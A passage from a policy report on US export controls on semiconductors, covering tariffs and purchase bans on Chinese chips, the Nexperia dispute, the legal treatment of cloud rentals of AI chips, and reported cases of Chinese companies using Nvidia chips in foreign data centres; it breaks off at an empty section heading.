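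BIS counted a chip as Chinese only if its wafer came from a Chinese-owned contract factory in China. Including wafers from foreign-owned factories there, such as those of Samsung and Texas Instruments, raised the share of products affected from 66% to 84%. If a plant in China cut, packaged and tested chips from a European wafer, those chips did not count as Chinese.

### The ban on federal purchases

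Congress had already passed one restriction on Chinese chips before the debate about older nodes began. Section 5949 of the defence act for fiscal year 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC or two Chinese memory makers, YMTC and CXMT. The government can add other companies that it finds to have ties to the Chinese state. The ban covers all chips from these companies, whatever the node. Unlike the arguments about trade, its main justification is that a hostile manufacturer could build a hidden weakness into a chip, and that the weakness would be much harder to find once the chip is inside a product.

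The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), a draft rule from February, explains how the ban would work from 23 December 2027. Before making an offer to an agency, a company would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into where its chips come from and certify that none is prohibited. If it later discovered a prohibited chip, it would have 72 hours to report it. Small purchases are not exempt. For critical systems, the ban also covers products that work with a product containing a prohibited chip. For instance, an agency could not buy a ground station for such a system if the drone it controls has a prohibited chip.

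Agencies can keep and repair equipment they already have, and commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until 23 December 2028. Compliance will still be difficult, because suppliers in the BIS survey could name the Chinese factory for only 23% of the products used in defence that contained or probably contained Chinese-made chips. The ban's effect on the wider market will probably be modest, since companies that sell nothing to the federal government can still buy from SMIC, and only about 10% of the surveyed companies' product sales went into government supply chains.

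### The tariffs

The United States has taxed Chinese chips since 2018, when the first Trump administration imposed a 25% tariff under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. This law allows the US Trade Representative (USTR) to act against unfair foreign practices. The US International Trade Commission estimated that the tariff cut direct imports of Chinese chips by about 72%. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced that the rate would double to 50% by 2025.

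Most Chinese chips probably enter the country inside other products, and neither rate applied to those. The component tariff that the House committee wanted would cover them, but it would have to be very high. If a $500 imported washing machine contained $5 worth of Chinese chips, a 50% tariff on the chips would add $2.50 to its price, which is unlikely to make anyone redesign the machine. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggested 200% or more. Customs officers would also have to know which chips were in the machine, and the BIS survey found that many manufacturers did not know this themselves.

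On 23 December 2024 the Biden administration opened a new Section 301 case on China's older-node chips, including those inside finished products. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told the investigators that many chip designers without their own factories worried about the lack of investment in older-node capacity outside China, and it asked for policies to build up domestic production. A tariff might make such investment more attractive, but new factories would not be ready by the time it took effect.

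The Trump administration finished the case exactly a year after it began. According to USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025), China had issued more than 100 plans for its chip industry in 25 years, and its last published targets were 56% of the international market and 80% of the domestic one. USTR concluded that China was targeting the industry for dominance, and that this burdened American commerce by taking sales from American companies and creating dependence. These ambitious targets are evidence of what Beijing wanted, but they do not measure how much of the market it had captured.

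The penalty was a new tariff, initially set at 0%. It is due to rise on 23 June 2027 to a rate that USTR must announce at least 30 days before, and any increase will be added to the existing 50% tariff. The new tariff covers products from diodes to processors and memory chips, as well as blank wafers and the purified silicon used to make them. The product list does not distinguish between process nodes, so the tariff applies to Chinese chips of every generation, although the case was about older chips. The tariff does not apply to chips inside finished goods, which the investigation had also covered.

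The delay was clearly useful in negotiations with China. Washington and Beijing had agreed to a trade truce in autumn 2025, and JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip* points out that an unspecified future rate gave President Trump something to offer or threaten in the next talks. A separate 25% tariff on certain chips from any country followed in January 2026, and it too excluded finished goods at first. None of these tariffs would discourage a foreign manufacturer from putting a Chinese chip in a product for the American market.

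### The Nexperia dispute

While USTR was still working on its case, a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia showed what happens when Chinese supply is cut. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes cheap older-node chips for tasks such as starting a car's windscreen wipers or opening its windows. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech has owned it since 2018. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and the BIS rule of 29 September 2025 on subsidiaries extended the restrictions to Nexperia, according to S&P Global (2025).

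The next day the Dutch government invoked its Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952, giving itself power over Nexperia's decisions. The government said in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) that the chief executive had been improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign entity, and that Europe might lose access to the chips in an emergency. In a separate case, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and placed nearly all the company's shares under a trustee.

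Beijing responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, so the effects were quick. By the end of October, Honda had halved output at its Canadian factory and shut its Mexican one, as Transport Topics' *Global Carmakers Brace for Production Cuts on Chip Shortage* (2025) reported. Volkswagen had about a week's supply of parts left, while Toyota was barely affected. Other companies made equivalent chips, but the European carmakers' association told Just Auto that approving them and raising production would take several months, and that stocks might run out within weeks.

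This is strong evidence for the dependence argument. Beijing was willing to stop the supply of very cheap parts, and car factories overseas closed within a month. The stoppage also won Beijing concessions. China agreed to allow exports of the chips again as part of the trade truce, the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November 2025, and BIS suspended its rule on subsidiaries the same month.

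The case is a much weaker argument for controlling older-node tools. Nexperia made its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and sent many of them to Dongguan for packaging and testing. Carmakers therefore depended on a Chinese packaging plant, and restricting lithography machines would not have changed that. BIS would not have counted these chips as Chinese in its survey either. Beijing acted only after Washington and The Hague had moved against a Chinese-owned company, so the episode supports warnings about retaliation as much as warnings about dependence.

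During the dispute, Nexperia's Dutch headquarters also withheld supplies by no longer sending wafers to Dongguan. Even when Beijing allowed exports again, each half of the company lacked what the other had, and both began to build replacements. The head of the Chinese business told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026) that the business had started early production with Chinese-made wafers in July and August 2026, and expected its three main product lines to have a wholly Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. The Dutch side has been adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring other manufacturers.

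Nexperia is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain in China, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026). On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business and allowed the officials running Nexperia to look for new investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials want to leave it with the Chinese operations and a minority stake in the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny that they are seeking to divide the company, but say that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia, partly because of export controls.

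## Rented computing outside the law and the first attempts to reach it, 2009 to May 2025

The debate about older-node chips was over which goods to restrict, while the debate about rented chips was over whether export law applied at all. BIS decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and later attempts to limit such rentals had to work around that decision.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

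In October 2008 BIS received a letter asking how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to companies that let customers store data or run programs on their computers over the internet. The writer explained that these companies cannot see which programs their customers run. BIS replied in January 2009 with an advisory opinion, a formal answer about how its rules apply to a particular set of facts.

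The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commodities, software and technology. A provider that rents out computing capacity sends the customer none of these, so the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that the service is not subject to the EAR. If the provider also sent the customer nonpublic software or technical instructions, it would be exporting those, but the computing would still not be an export.

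The results of the computing do leave the country, so BIS had to decide who was exporting them. Under the EAR, an exporter must be in the United States and must have the authority of a party that receives the main benefit of the transaction. BIS concluded that a foreign customer was not the exporter because it was outside the United States. The provider was not the exporter either, because the customer received the main benefit, unless the provider was acting as the customer's agent. In 2009 the results might have been the output of an engineering simulation, but once companies began to train AI models on rented chips, the result could be a trained model.

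BIS also told providers that they did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. An existing licence exception let companies export computers on condition that nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, did not use them, in person or remotely. BIS relaxed this condition by deciding that it did not apply when a cloud system spread its work over many machines and nobody could tell which one a customer was using.

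One remaining restriction covered cloud computing because it applies to services as well as goods. "US persons", including American companies, need a licence for any service they know will directly help with missiles in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, but a provider that could not see its customers' programs, and did not have to ask who they were, would rarely be aware of even a high probability.

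In November 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* applied the same reasoning to software that customers use on an American server without downloading it. Customers send data to the server and get processed data back, but the software stays on the server and so is not exported. Some foreign government offices could therefore use certain encryption programs on an American server without the licence they would have needed to download them. DeButts (2014) counted this as the third BIS opinion on cloud services and thought it completed the guidance on how providers could legally serve customers abroad without a licence.

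Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objected that a foreigner who runs Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as they would from their own hard drive. The same is true of training a model on a rented AI chip. But the EAR were written to control what a supplier sends, and BIS's answer was consistent with that.

### Chinese companies begin to rent

Neither the October 2022 controls nor the Entity List covered renting access to chips, so a cloud provider could rent a Chinese company the same A100s that Nvidia now needed a licence to sell it. A Chinese cloud provider could even buy controlled chips for a data centre inside the United States, because a domestic sale is not an export.

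In March 2023 the Financial Times, citing two iFlytek employees, reported that the state-backed voice recognition company, on the Entity List since 2019, was renting A100s. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* reproduces the opening of the report. A summary, *Loopholes Help Chinese Companies Get US Chips*, adds that an unnamed American company was offering A100s to Chinese customers over the cloud because its lawyers believed the controls did not limit cloud computing. An executive at a cloud provider in Shenzhen said many customers had approached it through shell companies.

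This showed that companies on the Entity List could use controlled chips, but it provided little evidence about foreign data centres. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that the report did not establish that iFlytek's provider was outside China. A provider in China could have been renting out A100s that it bought before the controls.

Reuters later found clearer evidence of foreign cloud use in Chinese tender documents. According to Asia Financial, Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) to use A100 and H100 chips on Amazon's cloud through a Chinese intermediary. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) assumes in its cost estimates that an H100 rents for $5 an hour. At that price, the university's payment would cover about 5,600 chip-hours, or one eight-chip server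 for a month, while training a large language model takes over a million chip-hours.

### What BIS could do under existing law

In May and June 2023, researchers at CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a two-part study of the government's options. The usual export controls could not cover a service, so the researchers looked to the rule on US persons. The rule covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, American companies, and anyone located in the United States. It does not cover an American company's separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries, but it does cover Americans who work for them.

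One option was to forbid US persons to give anyone in China remote access to chips above the 2022 thresholds. The other would have forbidden American cloud providers to supply computing on any chips, advanced or ordinary, in support of China's military, security or intelligence services.

The narrower option had a firmer legal basis. Since January 2021 the EAR had barred US persons from supporting foreign military intelligence, a term that covers only the intelligence arms of armed forces. In December 2022 Congress gave BIS authority over American support for foreign military, security and intelligence services. BIS had not yet used this power when CSET published the second part. The researchers thought BIS "arguably" had the authority for the broader option.

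Both options depended on an American taking part in the sale. The researchers gave the example of a data centre in Indonesia owned by a French provider such as OVHcloud. If an American employee helped to sell computing to a Chinese customer, BIS could regulate what that employee did. If no American was involved, the United States had no control over the service. Foreign providers could avoid the rule by taking Americans off their China sales teams, but American providers could not avoid it. No other country had a similar rule to close this gap.

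Cloud providers also had no duty to find out where their customers were. BIS could penalise a provider only if it later discovered that the provider had knowingly served a prohibited customer. CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) concluded that the broader option did not look feasible and might do harm. It said a measure aimed at particular Chinese organisations might be more workable, but warned that China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it nearly impossible to be sure that any Chinese company is purely commercial.

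BIS could also have reached foreign data centres by attaching conditions to chip export licences, as it later did for the H200. Tan notes that it had not historically done so, and the method works only where a licence is required. At the start of 2024, AI chips going to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates needed a licence, but those going to India did not.

### The request for comments

The October 2023 rule limited chip sales to Chinese-owned companies worldwide, partly because of cloud computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that these companies might otherwise set up servers in other countries and continue to train AI models there. The limit restricted what Chinese-owned cloud providers could buy, but it did not apply to American, Japanese or Malaysian providers with Chinese customers. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced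 Computing* (2023) notes that the rule placed no restrictions on cloud providers.

Instead, BIS asked the public what regulations might be necessary when cloud customers develop large AI models with "potential capabilities of concern", and how a provider could recognise such work. The request was not limited to Chinese customers and imposed no requirements. BIS also asked about a technical alternative in which chips could work together in groups of up to, for example, 256, but could communicate only very slowly outside the group. Such chips could train small or medium-sized models, and BIS suggested that it might exempt them from the controls.

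The replies are a good record of the disagreement over whether renting needed controls at all.

### Whether renting is safer than selling

Heim and Egan told BIS that cloud computing is easier to control than chips. Once a chip has left the country, the seller cannot see who is using it or what for, and cannot turn it off. A cloud provider supplies computing power hour by hour and can stop at any time. It already records how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing.

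They proposed know-your-customer checks for anyone using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, a threshold above the largest models of the time. At 40% of an H100's rated 16-bit speed, a run of that size would occupy about 48,000 chips for 60 days and cost at least $350 million, so a provider would almost certainly notice it. The provider would watch for customers passing 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold would have to pass the check or lose access.

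Heim and Egan thought a provider could usually tell training from running a finished model for the public by the type of cluster and the pattern of traffic, without reading the customer's code. Training keeps thousands of closely connected chips exchanging data with one another, with little traffic to the outside. Running a public model produces a steady stream of short messages to many addresses.

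They would have cut off only "entities of concern", such as companies on the Entity List, and for the time being opposed a ban on all Chinese customers. They argued that American developers would probably reach the next generation of models first, so Washington would learn from those developers' safety tests whether such models were dangerous. If so, it could quickly extend the restrictions to other Chinese customers.

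The main weakness of this argument is that closing an account stops further work but cannot bring back a model the customer has already downloaded. The customer can run the model on chips in China, copy it, or pass it to the army. The provider would have to act before training ended. In Heim and Egan's example of a 60-day run, the first warning would leave about 30 days to act. But the warning leads only to an identity check, and a Chinese company that was not on the Entity List would pass it and keep the model. Their plan to restrict more customers once a danger was known would come too late for models already trained.

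Even so, renting is safer than selling. A company that buys the chips can train the same model, then use them to train the next one or hand them to a military laboratory. But the United States had already refused to sell these chips to China, so the choice was between renting and providing no access, and renting gives Chinese developers more computing power. Tan reports that supporters of cloud controls consider it inconsistent to restrict a chip while letting the same customer rent its computing power. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls.

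Opponents therefore had to show that a ban would achieve little or have high costs. CSET (2024) made this case in its reply to BIS, arguing that few Chinese companies were training leading models on foreign clouds and that the October 2023 rule had already dealt with the most worrying route, Chinese-owned data centres abroad. China's Data Security Law also requires official approval before companies send certain kinds of data out of the country. CSET expected demand for foreign computing to grow if the chips available in China fell further behind. Its case against a ban was therefore strongest in the short term, and larger rentals by Chinese companies in 2025 weakened it.

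Some of the costs CSET had in mind were commercial. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world cloud market in early 2023, but foreign competitors were buying the same chips. Yotta, an Indian company, had ordered 16,000 H100s for delivery by July 2024 and planned to order as many again. If only American providers had to turn Chinese customers away, those customers could go to companies like Yotta. Heim and Egan accepted that this could happen over time but thought it would be slow, because data protection laws and the need for a nearby data centre tie many customers to their providers. This argument is more persuasive for ordinary business customers than for AI developers, who can train a model far from its users.

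CSET also warned that a ban would push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips. More users would give designers more experience and encourage programmers to write software for those chips. As with the H20, Beijing's own protection of Chinese chipmakers weakens this argument.

Another argument for leaving the cloud open was that Washington could use it to learn about Chinese AI. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. But CSET expected organisations working for China's military to avoid foreign clouds for this reason. Tan likewise suspects that Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries to those in the United States. Any intelligence would mostly concern commercial developers rather than the most sensitive customers.

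### The know-your-customer proposal of January 2024

The next step, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), was a draft rule aimed at foreign hackers, who rent American servers for an attack and then quickly move to others. It relied on emergency powers and two presidential orders rather than the EAR. The first order, from January 2021, called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The second, President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, added a call for reports on the training of large models.

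The proposal would have required American cloud providers and their American resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. According to Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two CSET researchers, a provider would have collected information including the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses. A provider would also have had to tell the Commerce Department when it knew that a transaction could let a foreign customer train a large AI model that might help with hacking. The department could have barred or limited accounts for a foreign person, or for customers in a foreign country, after finding a pattern of abuse.

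The proposal would not have stopped a Chinese company from renting AI chips for ordinary use under its real name, although the government might have received a report. But it would have given BIS the information that the 2023 study had found missing.

Industry had been objecting since BIS first asked about identity checks in 2021. Most commenters at the time expected high costs, and some thought skilled hackers would evade the checks anyway. Others feared that the power to close accounts would drive customers to foreign providers. The software industry association SIIA, replying to the October 2023 request, complained about overlapping rules and possible harm to American providers' standing abroad. To address the worries about cost, BIS proposed standards that took account of a provider's size and risks, and an exemption for providers with good anti-abuse programmes.

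Heim and Egan had also tried to answer the complaint about cost. Financial companies in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on compliance in 2022, but they check all their customers. A check that began at 10^26 operations would affect only a handful of AI developers, all of them rich. That is a fair defence of their own scheme, and perhaps of the reports on large models, but not of BIS's identity checks, which would have applied to foreign customers renting a single ordinary server.

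Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but wanted BIS to delay the reports on AI training until allies had similar rules. Otherwise, foreign developers could avoid the reports by moving to a provider outside American jurisdiction. They also found the definition too broad, because nearly any recent language model can write code and so might help a hacker. And they questioned why BIS wanted to monitor training, since criminals had already used Llama 2, which anyone could download, and so had no need to train a model.

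Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. BIS had not adopted a final rule when President Trump revoked the October 2023 order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but the 2021 order on identity checks stayed in force.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released a much larger rule, the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office. It extended chip licensing to most of the world, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes. The rule affected cloud providers mainly as buyers of chips. Large American and allied providers could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they had to meet security requirements, keep at least 75% of their AI computing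 power in the United States and close allied countries, and put no more than 7% in any other single country.

The rule also controlled model weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. A company would need a licence to send unpublished weights to most countries if training the model had taken more than 10^26 operations. This applied even to models trained abroad if the developer had used controlled American chips. BIS was now trying to control the result of the computing, which in 2009 it had treated as no concern of the provider's. But the threshold was very high, and the control did not apply to published weights, such as those released by DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers.

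Industry opposed the rule before it appeared. In SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), a letter to two senior White House officials, trade groups argued that limiting the supply of AI chips would alienate partners, slow growth in poorer countries and let China gain influence there. The last point assumes that China has chips to offer, but Tan (2026) found that Chinese suppliers had a severe shortage of AI chips for export, which suggests that the danger was longer-term.

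The rule took effect on publication, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of it, and a year for some of the conditions on data centres. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and cloud providers never had to comply with it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

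### The guidance of May 2025

On the same day, 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with rented computing more directly in its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), which updated its earlier advisory opinions. BIS had now determined that access to AI chips for training models could help China and other countries under a US arms embargo with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

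According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, someone might need a licence in three situations, but only if they know that the model is for one of these two purposes. A company might need one to send AI chips to a foreign cloud provider that will use them to train such a model for a Chinese customer. A provider that already has the chips might also need one, because the EAR can treat a change in the use of exported goods as a transfer. A US person might need one to provide any service that supports the training.

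These rules already existed, and BIS had said in 2009 that the one on US persons applied to cloud services, but the guidance made it harder for companies to plead ignorance. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that the documents were not regulations but gave exporters "knowledge" that could trigger a licence requirement. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* likewise concludes that BIS had put cloud providers on notice about customers with headquarters in China, and could in some cases use this to argue that a provider knew of a violation. BIS had told providers in 2009 that they need not ask about nationality, but a careful provider now had good reason to ask who owned a Chinese customer and what it was training.

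BIS also threatened foreign companies that might be beyond the reach of its export rules. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a foreign company could end up on the Entity List for training models that might support these uses, even if it had broken no export rule. This was a serious threat to a cloud provider in Malaysia or Indonesia, because a listed company would struggle to buy more Nvidia chips.

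The guidance still did not affect most Chinese customers. "Military intelligence" remained a narrow category that excluded ordinary commercial training. A Chinese company could rent thousands of Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train a chatbot, and neither it nor the provider needed a licence. To change that, BIS would have to treat remote access itself as something it could license. The Remote Access Security Act would have given it that power explicitly, but the bill stalled in the Senate after passing the House in 2024.

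## How Chinese companies used US chips abroad, 2025 and 2026

After the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, Chinese companies steadily moved more of their model training to other countries, mostly in South-East Asia, according to Techzine's summary of a Financial Times investigation. By late 2026, rented capacity abroad had become a "crucial workaround" for developers of advanced models, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

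### Renting, owning and smuggling

Renting chips from a foreign cloud provider is one of three practices that news reports often treat as the same. US law generally allowed Chinese companies to do this until BIS issued its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, unless the provider knew the work would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

A Chinese company can also buy chips for a subsidiary in a country such as Malaysia. This has required a US licence since 17 November 2023, but between May 2025 and May 2026 some exporters doubted that the requirement still applied.

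Smuggling means taking controlled chips into China without a licence, and US law has forbidden it since the controls began. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, notes that selling such chips is legal inside China, which helps explain why dealers there advertise them openly.

Chips installed in foreign data centres can later be smuggled into China. In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, alleged that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop a model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips were first installed in data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them, and after server companies had inspected the installations, the machines were taken apart and shipped to China. If the account is right, the inspectors would have seen an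 ordinary foreign data centre.

### The documented rentals

The best-documented case is fairly small. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained the use of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The Wall Street Journal traced the sale, and PC Gamer gives the main steps. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. Aivres sold 32 GB200 racks, each with 72 chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million, and Indosat provided the computing power to INF Tech.

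The chips stayed in Indonesia, although PC Gamer describes them as having made their way to China. INF Tech was not on the Entity List, and lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal, according to Tom's Hardware. Inspur, a Chinese company on the list since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, a stake too small to trigger BIS's 50% ownership rule even if the rule were not suspended.

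INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells may be more capable than Tan suggests. Tan thinks they are enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts a B200, a chip of the same generation, as about 2.5 H100s, which would make the cluster equal to roughly 5,750 H100s. At 40% of its rated 8-bit speed, it could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in about 25 days. A run ten times larger would take more than eight months, so the cluster would be a poor choice for training the very largest models.

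ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made much larger arrangements. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with a South-East Asian company, Aolani Cloud, to install about 500 Blackwell systems containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion if the plan went ahead, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). Aolani was buying the servers from Aivres. By the same conversion, the installation would have the computing power of about 90,000 H100s, nearly 16 times that of INF Tech's.

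Tencent reportedly used a Japanese provider, Datasection. The Financial Times, quoted by Wccftech, reported that Datasection had more than $1.2 billion in contracts with one large customer for much of its stock of 15,000 Blackwell chips. People familiar with the deal identified the customer as Tencent, acting through a third party. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would neither confirm nor deny this to Barron's, according to Asianet Newsable.

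DIGITIMES reports that Datasection was installing 10,000 of the newer B300 chips in Sydney and had bought 5,000 B200s separately, so two-thirds of the "Japanese" capacity was in Australia. Tan instead describes this as a deal for 15,000 B200s. Nobody has published the exact number of chips reserved for Tencent.

Tencent and ByteDance also signed with Nscale, a British cloud provider backed by Nvidia. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nscale's deals with Chinese companies were worth about $3 billion, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026). Tencent planned to use about 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia, and ByteDance had leased capacity in Iceland and Norway. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) adds that ByteDance had provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in the previous year.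 Nscale had discussed a lease with Alibaba, but they had not reached a final agreement.

In a deal this large, the difference between renting chips and owning them is mostly legal. Aolani reportedly had only about $100 million of hardware before the ByteDance deal, so one customer prompted a build-out about 25 times as large. A provider that depends so heavily on one customer has little incentive to scrutinize that customer's work.

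Alibaba's use of foreign data centres is less well measured. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba was training its latest Qwen models in South-East Asia, but public accounts do not include the number of chips used. The clearest figures for Alibaba's foreign dealings come from its transactions with Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore.

Smaller customers also rented US chips abroad. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models there and take them home, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said it was verifying the story. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes a fund that signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers for a Malaysian data centre. One investor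 said the fund's managers had urged moving quickly "before the rules tighten up". Tan also counts at least 11 organisations linked to the Chinese state that sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds, though this is weaker evidence than if they had obtained it.

### A year of doubt about subsidiaries

The rule on subsidiaries should have been simpler, because buying a chip is plainly an export transaction. But the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025, moved the November 2023 requirement for the more powerful class of AI chips from one section of the regulations to another, where it became part of the new worldwide requirement.

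When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, an exporter could conclude either that only the new parts had gone, so a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia still needed a licence, or that BIS had stopped enforcing the whole worldwide requirement, including the older provision it had absorbed. BIS had promised a regulation formally rescinding the rule, which would have settled the matter, but a year later it had not published one.

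On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the non-enforcement policy was itself a "rule" and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expected little practical effect, since the office cannot make BIS enforce anything. Meanwhile, an anonymous paper circulating in Washington warned that "the floodgates have quietly opened."

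BIS responded on 31 May with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which states that the 2023 requirement still applies to Chinese-owned companies everywhere outside the United States. In BIS's view, the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule never suspended this requirement, because the requirement predates that rule. On this reading, unlicensed sales during the year when the requirement's status was in doubt were violations, and the guidance directs companies to the procedure for disclosing violations voluntarily.

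The guidance was more lenient about chips already in use. "Bona fide operators of data centers" that otherwise complied with the regulations could keep using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips "until further notice". BIS did not define "bona fide", so a Chinese subsidiary that had filled a data centre with chips in the previous year could argue that it was allowed to keep training models there. The allowance did not cover buying more chips, but the subsidiary could still rent from a provider without a Chinese parent.

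The number of chips sold this way is uncertain. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites an estimate of hundreds of thousands, which Reuters obtained from one unnamed source in the chip supply chain. An Nvidia official said the guidance changed nothing for the company because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter. If Nvidia followed the letter, either most of the chips reached Chinese subsidiaries through server makers and resellers, or the estimate is too high.

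### Megaspeed's chips and customers

Accounts of Megaspeed describe chip rental, chip ownership and alleged smuggling. Alice Huang founded the company in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia, according to Bloomberg (2026). By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia examined Megaspeed's sites, it recorded equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips.

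Some or all of the other 50,000 chips are suspected to have gone to China, but they could instead be in transit, in storage or at a site that nobody inspected. Epoch AI includes the 50,000 in its list of alleged diversions but allows in its model for the possibility that none reached China.

The evidence about Megaspeed's customers points mainly to Alibaba. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) traced a financing link between Alibaba and Megaspeed through their subsidiaries. Reuters then obtained internal Megaspeed records for 2024 and 2025. According to *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026), the records often list Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for Blackwell systems and computing capacity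 through 2028.

Megaspeed's records cover deals totalling $13.3 billion. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) describes them as contracts for Nvidia hardware covered by the controls on China. The total is nearly three times the value of the hardware Megaspeed is known to have imported by November 2025. It also includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it may count the same equipment more than once. About $300 million of it is for cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries.

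Whether Alibaba's part was lawful depends on what Apex received. Renting capacity from Megaspeed would have been legal at the time. If Apex took ownership of Blackwell systems, the supplier would have needed a licence, because Apex's ultimate parent is in China. The published descriptions mention both systems and capacity, so it is unclear which arrangement applied.

On 28 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang. Chips installed in Shanghai are not being rented abroad, and BIS was not licensing Blackwell chips for China. But Huang's link to the data centre is not evidence that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

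The Commerce Department had put both Megaspeed and Apex on the Entity List five days earlier, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). A listing is an administrative decision that does not require a conviction. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that his company had complied with export controls.

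### What the House committee found

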